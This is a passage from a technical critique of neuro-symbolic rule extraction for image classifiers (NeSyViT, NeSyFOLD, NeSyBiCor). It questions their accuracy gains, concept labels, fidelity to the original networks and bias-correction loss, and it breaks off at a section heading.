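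NeSyViT is more accurate than the standard transformer by 5.14 percentage points on average. (The conclusion of the journal version gives 5.4, apparently a misprint.) Most of the gain comes from three of the seven datasets. The differences add up to 36 points, of which 26 come from the sets with five and ten kinds of room and 7 from the set of desert roads, driveways and highways. On three other sets the gain is one or two points, some of which could be due to rounding. On the traffic signs, NeSyViT is one point less accurate. The published standard deviation of every accuracy is 0.00, so variation between runs doesn't explain the large gains.

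The programs are about as short as possible. A decision list for ten classes needs at least ten rules, and every rule except the last needs at least one condition. Across the seven sets, the average number of classes is 9.86 and the average size is 11.85, so most rules have a single condition.

These programs are so short that their logic adds little to the classification. If one unit is enough to distinguish bedrooms from everything else, the network has in effect classified the image before the program runs. NeSyViT's programs use 44 units for 43 traffic signs, or about one per class, although six binary units have 64 combinations and could have encoded them all.

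But classes sometimes share units. In the program for ten rooms in the appendix of Padalkar and Gupta's preprint, the bedroom rule requires unit 14 to be on and unit 83 to be off. The home office rule requires only unit 14 to be on, and the waiting room rule requires unit 83 to be on and unit 5 to be off.

The bedroom rule is at the top of the list and the other two are at the bottom. An image with unit 14 on reaches the home office rule only if unit 83 is also on, because otherwise the bedroom rule would already have applied. So, subject to the other rules, the program classifies an image as a bedroom if unit 14 is on and unit 83 is off, as a home office if both are on, and as a waiting room if unit 83 is on and unit 14 is off. The class depends on the combination of units, so it would be risky to assume that unit 14 detects something bedrooms and home offices have in common.

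Even a short program can contain unnecessary rules. In the appendix's program for desert roads, driveways and highways, the first rule assigns "highway" to every image for which the unit `buildings1` is off. The fourth assigns "highway" to every remaining image for which that unit is on. The first four rules therefore classify every image, so the fifth never applies, though its condition counts towards the program's size.

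### A program with three rules

Padalkar and Gupta discuss one program in detail. It classifies bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens with an accuracy of 99%:

```
target(X,'bedroom') :- bed1(X).
target(X,'bathroom') :- not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1(X).
target(X,'kitchen') :- refrigerator2(X).
```

In the table below, "kitchen unit" stands for the unit with the long name in the second rule.

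| `bed1` | Kitchen unit | `refrigerator2` | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | bedroom |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | bathroom |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | kitchen |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none |

Padalkar and Gupta point out that the interpreter reaches the second rule only if the bed unit is off. The full condition for a bathroom is therefore that both the bed unit and the kitchen unit are off. The second rule alone would label most bedrooms as bathrooms, since most bedrooms have no water cooler or refrigerator either. If each rule stated the conditions it inherits from the rules above it, the program would have six conditions instead of three.

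The program classifies an image as a bathroom if it has not classified it as a bedroom and the kitchen unit is off. It does not need any sign of a bathtub, toilet or sink. This works for a test set containing only these three rooms, but the program would also classify a photograph of a car park as a bathroom if both units were off.

The condition in the third rule can't help separate kitchens from the other rooms. An image that reaches this rule is either classified as a kitchen or left unclassified, depending on `refrigerator2`. Removing the condition would label every unclassified image a kitchen. Padalkar and Gupta also warn that only the bed unit responds clearly to one kind of object, so the names of the other two units may be misleading.

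The appendix has a different program for the same three classes:

| Rule | Class | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bedroom | `shower_screen1` is off |
| 2 | bathroom | a unit whose name lists seven concepts, including refrigerator, kitchen island and person, is off |
| 3 | kitchen | `bathtub1_mirror1` is off |

Every condition in this program requires a unit to be off, whereas the first program recognises bedrooms by a unit that is on. This program's first rule is accurate only if the unit `shower_screen1` is on for nearly all kitchens as well as nearly all bathrooms, so it can hardly be a detector of shower screens.

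The two programs probably come from different training runs. The contrastive loss rewards any encoding that keeps the classes apart, and many encodings do so equally well. Which units turn on for bedrooms may depend on the new layer's random initial weights. The two programs give different explanations of how a transformer recognises bedrooms, even though Padalkar and Gupta used the same method for both.

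### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

Padalkar and Gupta attribute the high accuracy to their loss terms. The entropy term reduces the information lost in binarisation, and the contrastive term groups the images by class, which makes accurate rules easier to find. This explains why the rules make good use of the new units, but not why NeSyViT outperforms a standard transformer, which doesn't need binarisation.

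The rules themselves cannot be the source of the gain. They use only the 128 zeros and ones, and an ordinary classifier could use the same values. The three-rule program is in fact equivalent to a simple linear classifier with these scores:

```
bedroom  = 4 · bed1
bathroom = 2 · (1 − kitchen unit)
kitchen  = 1 · refrigerator2
```

An image gets the class with the highest score, or no class if all three scores are 0. These scores give the same answer as the rules for every row of the table above. The same construction works for any decision list with one condition per rule, if each rule's weight is larger than the sum of the weights below it. The classification head that NeSyViT removes is also linear, so an ordinary head on the new units could match most of NeSyViT's programs. The accuracy must therefore come from the features and the way Padalkar and Gupta trained them.

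The apparent gain also depends on how the baseline was trained. Padalkar and Gupta trained the standard transformer with cross-entropy, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 32 on every dataset. They used the same learning rate and batch size for NeSyViT on the rooms and roads, so those settings do not explain the differences there. For the traffic signs, however, they multiplied NeSyViT's learning rate by ten and changed its loss weights without changing the baseline's settings. They do not report whether other settings would have raised the baseline's 76% on the ten rooms. The description of the training is also inconsistent. The main text gives a cosine schedule for the learning rate, but the appendix lists a patience and a decay factor, which belong to a different kind of schedule.

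Still, the standard transformer's 76% on the ten rooms is not obviously the result of poor training. The VGG16 networks in the NeSyFOLD experiments, which have a quite different architecture but were also trained with cross-entropy, performed similarly. They reached 70% on the same ten rooms and 85% on the five rooms, where the transformer reached 90%.

NeSyViT's 94% is the more surprising figure. Several of the ten classes overlap, since hotel rooms normally contain beds and a home office can look just like any other office. Across all ten, NeSyViT misclassifies 6 in every 100 images, compared with 24 for the standard transformer. The rules from the retrained VGG16 networks reached at most 63% on the ten rooms, below the accuracy of the networks themselves. Padalkar and Gupta do not break down the errors by class, so it is unclear whether NeSyViT learned to separate hotel rooms from bedrooms.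 A gain this large from a change in the training loss needs independent replication, including a check that no test images entered the training data.

To separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the training, one could train the transformer with NeSyViT's three loss terms and then fit an ordinary linear classifier to the 128 outputs. If this classifier also reached 94% on the ten rooms, the training would account for the whole gain and the rules would have preserved it. Padalkar and Gupta report no such comparison. Their results show that a very short program can classify accurately when the features suit it, but not that using logic makes a transformer more accurate.

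### The comparison with NeSyFOLD

Padalkar and Gupta also compare NeSyViT with NeSyFOLD by measuring how each system's accuracy differs from that of a standard network with the same architecture. NeSyViT gains 5.14 points on average, while NeSyFOLD, in its version with Elite BackProp, loses 10.14. NeSyViT's programs have an average size of 11.85, which is 67% smaller than NeSyFOLD's average of 36. They conclude that attention-based architectures have potential for classification with logic.

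The figure of 10.14 seems to come from subtracting the rules' fidelity, instead of their accuracy, from the network's accuracy. For the ten rooms, NeSyFOLD's network was 70% accurate, and its rules had 44% accuracy and 49% fidelity. The loss of accuracy was therefore 26 points, but the comparison lists it as 21. The same substitution reproduces the published figures for all seven datasets. NeSyFOLD's average loss calculated from the accuracies is 12.3 points, which is slightly worse than the published figure and in line with the 12 points that Padalkar and colleagues give in their paper on sparse filters.

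A larger problem is that the two systems differ in both architecture and training. NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp uses VGG16 and never trains its filters to be on or off, while NeSyViT uses a transformer and trains its units to be on or off from the start. The sparse-filter experiments help to separate the effects of these two differences because they kept VGG16 and changed the training. Their row in the table below is for TS3, the strategy that assigns filters to classes at random.

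| System | Network | Change in accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp | VGG16 | −12 points | 36 |
| Sparse filters (TS3) | VGG16 | −3 points | 17 |
| NeSyViT | ViT-Base | +5 points | 12 |

New training alone closed most of the gap in program size, cutting it from 36 to 17 against NeSyViT's 12, and about half of the gap in accuracy change. On the traffic signs, the programs from TS3 are smaller than NeSyViT's (43 against 51) but less accurate (95% against 98%). The paper on sparse filters appeared in January 2025, before the article on NeSyViT, but Padalkar and Gupta compare their system only with the older version of NeSyFOLD.

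The remaining difference between TS3 and NeSyViT could come from the transformer, the contrastive loss or the new layer. TS3's predicates still have to be norms of filters, each of which responds to local patterns. A unit in NeSyViT can be any weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the CLS state, which gives training much more freedom to make it fit a class. The same 128 units could be attached to VGG16, which also condenses each image into a list of numbers (4,096 of them) just before its class scores, and trained with the same three loss terms. Comparing the two networks would then show how much the transformer itself contributes.

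## Do the predicates mean what their labels say?

The names in an extracted program have no effect on its predictions. If someone renamed `bed1` to `unit106` throughout, the program would classify every image the same way, so high accuracy is no evidence that the names are right. Yet a reader relies on the names to understand a rule such as "bedroom if the bed unit is on".

### How the labelling algorithm works

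The algorithm that Padalkar and colleagues wrote for NeSyFOLD needs photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. They took these from ADE20K, which has a few such images for each kind of scene in their experiments. The algorithm goes through five steps for every filter that appears in the program.

1. It runs the annotated images through the network and picks the ten with the highest norm for the filter.
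2. It enlarges the filter's feature map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask, so that only the areas where the filter responded remain.
3. For each concept in the image, such as "bed" or "wall", it calculates the share of the remaining pixels that belong to the concept.
4. It adds up these shares over the ten images and normalises the totals.
5. It names the filter after the concept with the highest score and every other concept within a set margin of it.

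In the paper's example, a filter has scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers. With a margin of 0.1, its name is `cabinets1_door1`.

The algorithm names every filter, however poor the match. A filter whose responses are spread evenly over ten concepts scores 0.1 for each and gets a name that lists all ten. Other labelling methods can leave a unit unnamed. *From Colors to Classes* used CLIP-Dissect, which matches words to the images that activate a neuron most, and discarded every label with a below-average match. Only about 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each transformer layer kept a label. The paper also cites a user study by the inventors of CLIP-Dissect, in which roughly 55–80% of the descriptions fitted and 20–30% of the neurons had no simple description. If a similar share of NeSyFOLD's filters have no simple description, the labels on those filters are misleading.

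The name also comes from only the top ten images, while the predicate is true of every image whose norm exceeds the threshold. There could be thousands of these, and those just above the threshold may activate the filter for a different reason than the top ten.

The mask shows where a filter responded, but it may not show everything that caused the response. Each cell of the last feature map in VGG16 depends on an area of up to 196 by 196 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. A strong response at the position of a bed could therefore depend partly on the lamp and curtains around it.

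### How the overlap score favours large objects

Padalkar and colleagues call the score in the third step "IoU", short for intersection over union. The usual IoU divides the overlap between two areas by the total area that they cover together. Their formula divides it by the area of the mask alone:

```
published score = pixels in both concept and mask / pixels in mask

usual IoU       = pixels in both concept and mask / pixels in concept or mask
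```

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and the mask covers 200 of them, mostly around a lamp on a wall.

| | Wall | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the whole image | 500 | 80 |
| Pixels inside the mask | 120 | 70 |
| Published score | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Usual IoU | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The filter gets the label "wall" under the published score, even with a margin of 0.2, but "lamp" under the usual IoU. The mask contains nearly all of the lamp and only a quarter of the wall, but the published score doesn't count the parts of the wall outside the mask. A mask placed at random would on average score 0.50 for the wall and 0.08 for the lamp because of their sizes. Compared with these values, the filter is clearly selective for the lamp.

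The published score divides by the mask, which avoids a problem with the usual IoU. A filter that responds to headboards covers only a small part of each bed, so its IoU with "bed" would be low even if it never responded to anything else. Dividing each concept's score by the share of the image that the concept occupies would keep this advantage and reduce the bias.

Many names in the printed programs refer to large things, such as the names of the eight "cabinet" units in the workshop program and `wall3_cabinet2`, a filter in a later program by Padalkar and colleagues. The filters may respond to cabinets, but cabinets also fill much of a typical kitchen photograph, and their size alone would raise the score for that label.

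### How Padalkar and colleagues evaluated their labels

Padalkar and colleagues tested the labels on the three datasets with three classes each. For each dataset, they took one run of NeSyFOLD with ordinary training and one with Elite BackProp, and labelled each program using four margins, from 0.05 to 0.2. For every test image that the program classified correctly, they found the rule that had applied and the predicates in it that were true. They then looked at the image through each filter's mask and counted the filter's label as correct for that image if they could see at least one of its concepts. They call the average percentage of correct labels "adherence".

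Adherence rose with the margin on all the datasets. This was bound to happen, because a wider margin puts more concepts into each label, and a label succeeds if any one of them is visible through the mask. If each concept has an independent 50% chance of being visible, a label with one concept succeeds 50% of the time and a label with three succeeds 87.5% of the time, even if neither label describes what the filter detects.

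Filters trained with Elite BackProp had higher adherence overall than those trained without it. Their labels also contained fewer concepts at every margin, so longer labels can't explain the advantage. Padalkar and colleagues attribute it to the filters responding to smaller, more specific areas.

The test is still lenient. It has no baseline, such as the adherence of labels shuffled between filters, and "cabinet" would probably do well for almost any filter on kitchen images. It leaves out the images that the program got wrong, where a misleading label would do the most harm. It also covers only predicates that are true. In the rule "bathroom if the bed unit is off and the bathtub unit is on", the judges would check for a bathtub but not whether the bed unit turns on whenever there is a bed. Many rules depend on such negated conditions.

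### Where NeSyViT's labels fail

To check the labels the algorithm produced from NeSyViT's heatmaps, Padalkar and Gupta examined the five images that most strongly activated each of the three units in their program for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens. Unit 106, labelled `bed1`, consistently highlighted beds. Units 43 and 105 responded to mixtures of things. One is labelled `water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1` and the other `refrigerator2`. They attribute the mixtures to the fact that units in a vision transformer often respond to several regions and concepts at once.

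The heatmaps may be another cause. Padalkar and Gupta do not explain how they obtain a separate heatmap for each unit. All 128 units take the same CLS state as input, so the attention weights that produced it are the same for every unit. A heatmap based on these weights alone would show where the transformer gathered information about the whole image, and two units with the same ten strongest images would get the same name. If the heatmaps are of this kind, those of unit 106 show only that the transformer attends to beds in the images that activate the unit, which are bedrooms. Methods that also use gradients can produce a different heatmap for each unit.

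Labels fail more clearly in the programs in the appendix of Padalkar and Gupta's preprint. The reported accuracies limit how often each unit can be on or off, and several labels are inconsistent with these limits. The table assumes that each printed program is as accurate as the average for its dataset and that the test set has 1,000 images per class. The percentages are the most favourable possible to the label because they assign all of the program's errors to the classes concerned.

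| Classes | Rule | What the accuracy implies |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of road (99%) | street if `food_cart1` is on | The unit is on for at least 97% of streets |
| Five kinds of room (98%) | living room if `fireplace1` is on | The unit is on for at least 90% of living rooms |
| Ten kinds of room (94%) | kitchen if `floor1` is on | The unit is off for at least 80% of hotel rooms, home offices and waiting rooms |
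| Ten kinds of room (94%) | home office if `bed1` is on | The unit is on for at least 40% of home offices |

Few streets have food carts, but nearly every hotel room has a floor. The home office rule is even stranger, because it applies only when a second unit, `bed2`, is also on. Taken literally, the program describes a home office as a room with two kinds of bed, and a waiting room as a room with the second kind of bed and no bathtub.

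### Concepts or classes?

The `food_cart1` unit is on for nearly all streets and, since the program rarely makes mistakes, off for nearly all forest roads. A unit that detects streets would behave the same way, so the label may be wrong. The same doubt applies to units with plausible names. If `bed1` turns on for bedrooms in general, the rule "bedroom if the bed unit is on" amounts to "bedroom if the network has recognised a bedroom", which doesn't explain how the network recognises bedrooms.

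Units that respond to a whole class are likely, because the training losses use class labels but no object labels. Padalkar and Gupta write that they encourage each neuron to "activate primarily for images of a specific class". Their programs for 43 traffic signs use about 44 units, roughly one per sign, which looks more like a list of the classes than a set of concepts. Many signs share parts, such as a red border, a triangular shape or a digit, so a program built from concepts could combine a few of these parts in different ways.

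The sparsity loss for convolutional networks can even discourage filters from becoming object detectors. With ten kinds of room, TS3 randomly assigns 20 of the 512 filters to each class, so two classes share 0.8 filters on average (20 × 20 / 512). Nearly all of the filters assigned to bedrooms therefore have a target of 0 for hotel rooms. If one of these filters responded to every bed, it would be penalised for each hotel room with a bed in it. Training therefore pushes it towards features other than beds that distinguish bedrooms from hotel rooms.

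The objection is weaker for NeSyFOLD with ordinary training, which doesn't tie a filter to one class. The programs also use several filters per class, for example 206 filters for 43 classes of traffic signs. These filters are more likely to respond to parts that several classes share.

Padalkar and colleagues have some evidence that filters do correspond to recognizable objects. For each of three kinds of room, they took the first sparse filter that a rule required to be on and looked at the three images that activated it most. The bathroom filter typically highlighted toilets and sinks, the bedroom filter beds, and the kitchen filter stoves and cabinets. This held even for TS4, which was trained without a cross-entropy term. Padalkar and Gupta make a similar case for NeSyViT, arguing that people can inspect the heatmaps themselves when the automatic labels fail, which is practical because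 so few units appear in the rules.

Heatmaps help reject bad labels, as with units 43 and 105, but they can't easily distinguish a bed detector from a bedroom detector. The bed is usually the best sign that a room is a bedroom, so a unit trained to detect bedrooms will probably also respond most strongly to the bed. Padalkar and Gupta also plan to try labelling with multimodal language models such as GPT-4o. These would not depend on a fixed list of outlined objects, but the same ambiguity would remain if they worked from the same images and heatmaps.

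### Concept leakage and reasoning shortcuts

Similar problems occur even in systems that start with named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept-bottleneck models in 2020. These models first predict a set of concepts chosen by people, then predict the class from those concepts alone. Their training images are labeled with both the concepts and the class. A model for birds might predict "red wing" and "long beak" before it predicts the species.

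Concept leakage occurs when the predicted concepts carry information about the class that is unrelated to their names. Suppose two species both have red wings. The model could give "red wing" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other, and the final classifier could use the difference to tell them apart. A reader of the explanation would see only that both birds have red wings.

Binarisation removes this particular channel, since 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1. However, NeSyViT is trained without the concept labels used to penalise a concept-bottleneck model when "red wing" is on for a bird with brown wings. A NeSyViT unit can therefore carry any information that helps to separate the classes, and it is named only after training, from whichever objects the heatmaps cover.

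Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) review a related problem, called reasoning shortcuts, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. They study systems in which people write the rules in advance and a network learns to assign truth values to the symbols. A reasoning shortcut occurs when such a system follows the rules and predicts the right labels even though its symbols stand for the wrong things.

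Marconato and colleagues' main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network is trained only to predict whether the car should stop. It can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still be right every time, because both lead to the same action. More data of the same kind would not help, even if it included every combination of pedestrians and lights. They attribute the problem to rules that yield correct labels from wrong concepts and a network flexible enough to learn those concepts. They add that these shortcuts are hard to detect or prevent without labels for the concepts.

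A shortcut does no harm if accurate predictions are the only goal, but it becomes dangerous when someone reuses the symbols. If the same network runs an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may also drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. The explanations are also unreliable, since a red light may be given as the reason when the car stopped for a pedestrian.

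The definition does not strictly apply to NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT, which learn their rules and name the symbols last. If anything, they are less constrained. In the car example the rules are fixed and only the meanings of the symbols can vary, whereas in these systems both can change as long as the predicted classes are correct. In the appendix's program for three kinds of room, a unit named after shower screens is off for bedrooms, which shows how far a symbol's name can be from its meaning without any loss of accuracy.

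Reuse is also one of the purposes that Padalkar and colleagues have in mind for their predicates. They suggest that one could recognise a new class without retraining the network by writing a rule such as

```
target(X,'beach') :- sand(X), water(X).
```

The rule works only if the `sand` unit responds to sand wherever it appears. If the unit instead detects deserts, the rule will fail on beaches.

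### How to test a label

The most direct test is to erase the bed from photographs of bedrooms and check whether the unit turns off. ADE20K already contains the outlines of the beds, so the editing could be automated. The reverse test is to paste a bed into a photograph of a kitchen and check whether the unit turns on.

| Image | Bed detector | Bedroom detector |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom with the bed erased | off | on, if the other furniture is enough |
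| Bedroom with an equally large area of wall erased | on | on |
| Kitchen with a bed pasted in | on | off |

A unit that turns off when the bed disappears, but stays off when a bed appears in a kitchen, probably detects bedrooms mainly by their beds, so the label "bed" would be partly right. The second row is a control, because a large blank area makes an image unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could switch the unit off. Filling the gap with realistic floor and wall would reduce this risk.

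A simpler test, which needs no editing, is to compare images of the same class with and without the object. Suppose 700 of 1,000 kitchen photographs show a refrigerator. A refrigerator detector should be on for most of the 700 and few of the other 300, while a kitchen detector should be on for nearly all 1,000. This comparison removes the link between object and class that makes the heatmaps ambiguous, though kitchens with visible refrigerators may differ from the others in other ways.

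Padalkar and his co-authors report neither kind of test for NeSyFOLD or NeSyViT. VisionLogic, another system that extracts rules from vision models, does include a causal check of its concepts. Until someone runs such tests on NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT, their labels are best treated as hypotheses about the units.

### Are shorter programs easier to understand?

The NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT papers use rule-set size as a measure of interpretability, and the only evidence they cite for doing so is *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, a 2019 study by Isaac Lage and colleagues. Its controlled experiments used decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, about recipes and medical treatment. Participants had to work out what the rules would recommend, check whether a given recommendation was correct, or decide whether a change to the input would change the recommendation.

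People generally took longer to work with more complex rules. New intermediate terms, which the rules define and then use elsewhere, had the largest effect on response times, followed by the size of the rule set and then repeated conditions.

These results support the general preference for short programs, but rule-set size matches them only loosely. Exceptions such as `ab1` are the kind of intermediate term that slowed people most, yet each occurrence adds the same amount to the size as any other condition. The order of rules in a decision set also doesn't matter, so the study did not measure the effort of keeping track of all the earlier rules in a decision list.

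More importantly, the participants received both the rules and the inputs in words, so they never had to judge whether a condition held in a photograph or whether its name was accurate. A study could test the extracted programs by showing people a program and a photograph and asking them to predict the program's answer. NeSyViT's program for three kinds of road has only three conditions, but people who looked for a food cart in each photograph would fail to predict the answer "street" for most of the streets.

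## Do the rules describe the network or replace part of it?

Even if every label were accurate, a rule such as "bedroom if the bed unit is on" would describe how the extracted model decides, but not necessarily how the original network does.

Published descriptions tend not to distinguish rules that describe a network from rules that replace part of it. Padalkar and colleagues present NeSyFOLD as a global explanation of a convolutional network's predictions and, in the same sentence, as a model that can make predictions "instead of the CNN". Padalkar and Gupta stress that NeSyViT's rules are "not merely post-hoc", meaning that they are part of the classifier. Sawant and Krejčí describe NeSyViT as extracting rules "directly from Transformer architectures", although they also explain that it replaces the transformer's final layer. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic methods for explaining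 deep networks, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano find that the wider literature also mixes extraction from finished networks with designs that are hybrid from the start.

At least three claims are in play, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The rules decide what the extracted model answers | None needed, because the model is built that way |
| The rules give the same answers as the original network | Fidelity, measured on the same images |
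| The rules use the same information as the original network | An intervention that changes this information |

### What accuracy implies about fidelity

Fidelity is measured against the original network, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes as an oracle, so rules are scored as correct even when they reproduce the network's mistakes.

When a paper gives only the accuracies of two classifiers, *a* and *b*, they still limit how often the classifiers can agree:

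```
a + b − 1  ≤  fidelity  ≤  1 − |a − b|
```

If a network has an accuracy of 97% and the rules have an accuracy of 93%, the network is wrong on 3% of the images and the rules on 7%. Both are therefore right, and so agree, on at least 90% of the images. They agree on exactly 90% if they never make a mistake on the same image. They can agree on at most 96%, because the rules are wrong and the network is right on at least 4% of all the images.

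The range of possible fidelity narrows as both classifiers become more accurate. For NeSyFOLD on the ten kinds of room, the accuracies are 70% and 42%, so fidelity could be anywhere from 12% to 72%. The measured value is 46%.

Padalkar and Gupta's article on NeSyViT reports accuracy and program size but not fidelity. It isn't clear which network they could have measured fidelity against, since NeSyViT gives no answers without its rules. The standard transformer in their experiments gives answers without rules, but it is a different network, trained separately. If NeSyViT and the transformer were tested on the same images, their accuracies would allow the following agreement, give or take a percentage point for rounding.

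| Classes | Standard transformer | NeSyViT | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 98% | 99% | 97–99% |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97% | 99% | 96–98% |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91% | 98% | 89–93% |
| Five kinds of room | 90% | 98% | 88–92% |
| Ten kinds of room | 76% | 94% | 70–82% |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 97–99% |

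On the ten kinds of room, NeSyViT is 18 percentage points more accurate than the standard transformer, the largest gain that Padalkar and Gupta report. The two must therefore give different answers for at least 18% of the images, though a reader might think that the rules explain the transformer. More accurate rules would raise this minimum. To explain the transformer, a program would have to repeat its mistakes. A program that was always right would agree with the transformer only on the 76% of images that the transformer gets right, and would not show why it fails on the other 24%.

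### Agreement for different reasons

High fidelity isn't enough either. Suppose a network has one unit for buildings and one for open sky, and the test set contains 500 streets and 500 desert roads. The network's later layers use only the building unit, but the extracted rule uses only the sky unit.

| Images | Building | Open sky | Network: street if building is on | Rule: street if open sky is off |
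|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 streets | 1 | 0 | street | street |
| 500 desert roads | 0 | 1 | desert road | desert road |
| Desert road with the sky cropped out | 0 | 0 | desert road | street |
| Street under a wide sky | 1 | 1 | street | desert road |

Fidelity on the 1,000 test images is 100%. The last two rows are not in the test set, and the rule gets both wrong while the network gets both right.

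FOLD-SE-M could easily produce this rule. In the training table, `building(X)` and `not open_sky(X)` hold for exactly the same images, so they get the same score, and the choice between them depends on how the program breaks ties. The algorithm has no access to the later layers, so it cannot base the choice on which unit the network relies on.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same problem in ordinary tabular data. Because variables are often correlated, an explanation model may depend on different variables from the black box it imitates. In its example, the explanation model can depend on race even when the black box does not. Filters in a convolutional network are probably at least as correlated as variables in a table, since several filters often respond to similar things.

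An intervention can separate the two explanations. Researchers can crop the sky out of photographs of desert roads and run the original network on them. They can also set the sky filter's feature map to zero, leave the later layers in place, and check whether the network's answer changes as the rules predict. Researchers test proposed circuits in much the same way.

This test would be straightforward for NeSyFOLD with ordinary training, because the original network still has its last layers. In one program from the workshop paper on NeSyFOLD, the first rule for forest roads requires the filter `trees2`. If that filter is switched off, the program moves on to its later rules and may classify the image differently. But the network has 511 other filters in the same layer, some of which also respond to trees, so it may still classify the image as a forest road. Padalkar and colleagues do not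 report such a test, so it is unknown how far their rules reflect the original network's decisions.

### If the rules replace the network

A supporter of rule extraction can reply that none of this matters if people use the extracted model instead of the original network. Once the network is out of service, nobody needs to know how it would have classified a photograph, so the rules need to be accurate but don't need to be faithful to the network.

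Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes, which is likely to perpetuate bad practices. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* adds that, in practice, a black box with a separate explanation model leaves its developer with two models to troubleshoot. It also argues against perfect fidelity, because nobody would need the black box if the explanation always gave the same answers.

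The reply works well for NeSyViT. In the published results, replacing a standard transformer with it lowers accuracy by one point on traffic signs and raises it on everything else tested. The reply works much less well for NeSyFOLD with ordinary training, where replacing the last layers of the traffic sign network raises the error rate from 2% to 25%. It also doesn't help someone who has to explain past decisions, because the rules of a replacement network don't explain why the original misread a stop sign.

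One advantage of a deployed program is that its developer can check it exhaustively. NeSyViT's programs for classifying ten kinds of room use about 12 different units, and 12 units have only 4,096 combinations of on and off. A computer can list them all and find, for example, those that produce no class. The developer can also delete a rule and know exactly which combinations will get a different answer.

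But neither advantage applies below the layer that supplies the predicates. A standard classification head for ten classes on ViT-Base has 7,690 weights (768 plus a constant for each class). NeSyViT removes these and keeps the transformer's other 86 million or so. It also adds 98,432 in the concept layer, so the extracted model has more weights that nobody can interpret than the original did. NeSyFOLD removes far more, about 124 million weights in the standard VGG16, but it keeps the nearly 15 million in the convolutional layers, which turn pixels into features.

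Suppose NeSyViT mistakes a dining room for a kitchen because the unit labelled `floor1` is on. The justification stops at that unit, so a developer who wants to know why it was on for this floor and off for another faces the same problem as with the original transformer. The argument that a perfect explanation makes the black box superfluous also fails here, because the program can't classify an image until the rest of the network has computed its predicates. Rudin recommends a model that is interpretable by design, and only the top of an extracted model meets that description.

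### Changing the network through its rules

NeSyBiCor (Neuro-Symbolic Bias Correction), a system from the same research group, does change the network. In *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024) take a program extracted by NeSyFOLD, mark the concepts they think should not decide the class, and retrain the network to stop using them. Their motivating example is a well-known classifier that misclassified a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the background.

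In Padalkar and colleagues' running example, a network distinguishes desert roads from streets, and one of the extracted rules predicts "desert road" when a unit named `sky1` is on. Streets have sky above them too, so a person might reasonably want the network to rely on something else. Padalkar and colleagues listed unwanted and wanted concepts for each class. Sky is unwanted for every outdoor class. Buildings are unwanted for desert roads, forest roads and driveways but wanted for streets, while trees are unwanted for streets and highways but wanted for forest roads. For indoor classes, walls are always unwanted, as are floors in bathrooms and bedrooms, and cabinets in kitchens. Typical fixtures and furniture, such as toilets, beds and kitchen ranges, are wanted.

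The network can't use the word "sky" directly, so NeSyBiCor turns it into a list of numbers, or vector. It collects every filter that has "sky" in its label and counts in favour of the class, here `sky1` and `sky2`. For each filter, it takes the ten training images that activate it most, writes out their feature maps from that filter as vectors and averages them. It then averages the vectors for `sky1` and `sky2` to get the vector for "sky".

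Retraining then adds a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

```
similarity loss = Σ_i Σ_j [ λB · Σ_b cos(r_ij, r_b) − λG · Σ_g cos(r_ij, r_g) ]

total loss = cross-entropy + similarity loss,   with λB = 0.05 and λG = 0.001
```

Here r_ij is the feature map of filter *j* on image *i*, flattened into a vector. The vectors r_b belong to the unwanted concepts and r_g to the wanted ones. The cosine is 1 if two vectors have the same proportions, and 0 if one is zero wherever the other is not. Training therefore pushes every filter away from the unwanted vectors and, with a fiftieth of the weight, towards the wanted ones. The wanted and unwanted concepts presumably change with the class of the image, since buildings are wanted for streets and unwanted for desert roads, but the formula doesn't show this.

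A filter retrained to stop responding to blue sky may start responding to clouds, which the original vector doesn't cover. Every five epochs, NeSyBiCor therefore extracts a new program from the partly retrained network, calculates new vectors from it and averages them with the old ones. After 50 epochs of retraining, NeSyFOLD extracts the final program.

### What the vectors measure

The vectors have a weakness that follows from their definition. A feature map records where in the image a filter responded and how strongly, but not what the filter responds to. The vector for "sky" is therefore a map of where the sky filters respond, which in photographs of roads is the upper part of the picture.

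In a simple example, each map has four cells, listed from top left to bottom right, and the vector for "sky" is (6, 6, 0, 0). A filter that responds to treetops along the upper edge of a photograph might have the map (3, 3, 0, 0). Its cosine with "sky" is 1, so the loss penalises it in full. A filter that responds to the sky reflected in a wet road might have the map (0, 0, 4, 4), which has a cosine of 0 with "sky", so the loss does not penalise it.

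A penalty on responses near the top of the image will often reduce responses to the sky, because the sky is usually there. Position matches content less well indoors. Walls and cabinets can fill the same part of a kitchen photograph as the range and the sink, so the loss may push a filter both towards and away from the same position.

A filter that now responds only near the bottom of the image may still depend on the sky, because each cell of the last feature map can draw on most of the image. The labelling step uses only the location of the response, so it would name such a filter "road" or "ground".

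### How the rules changed

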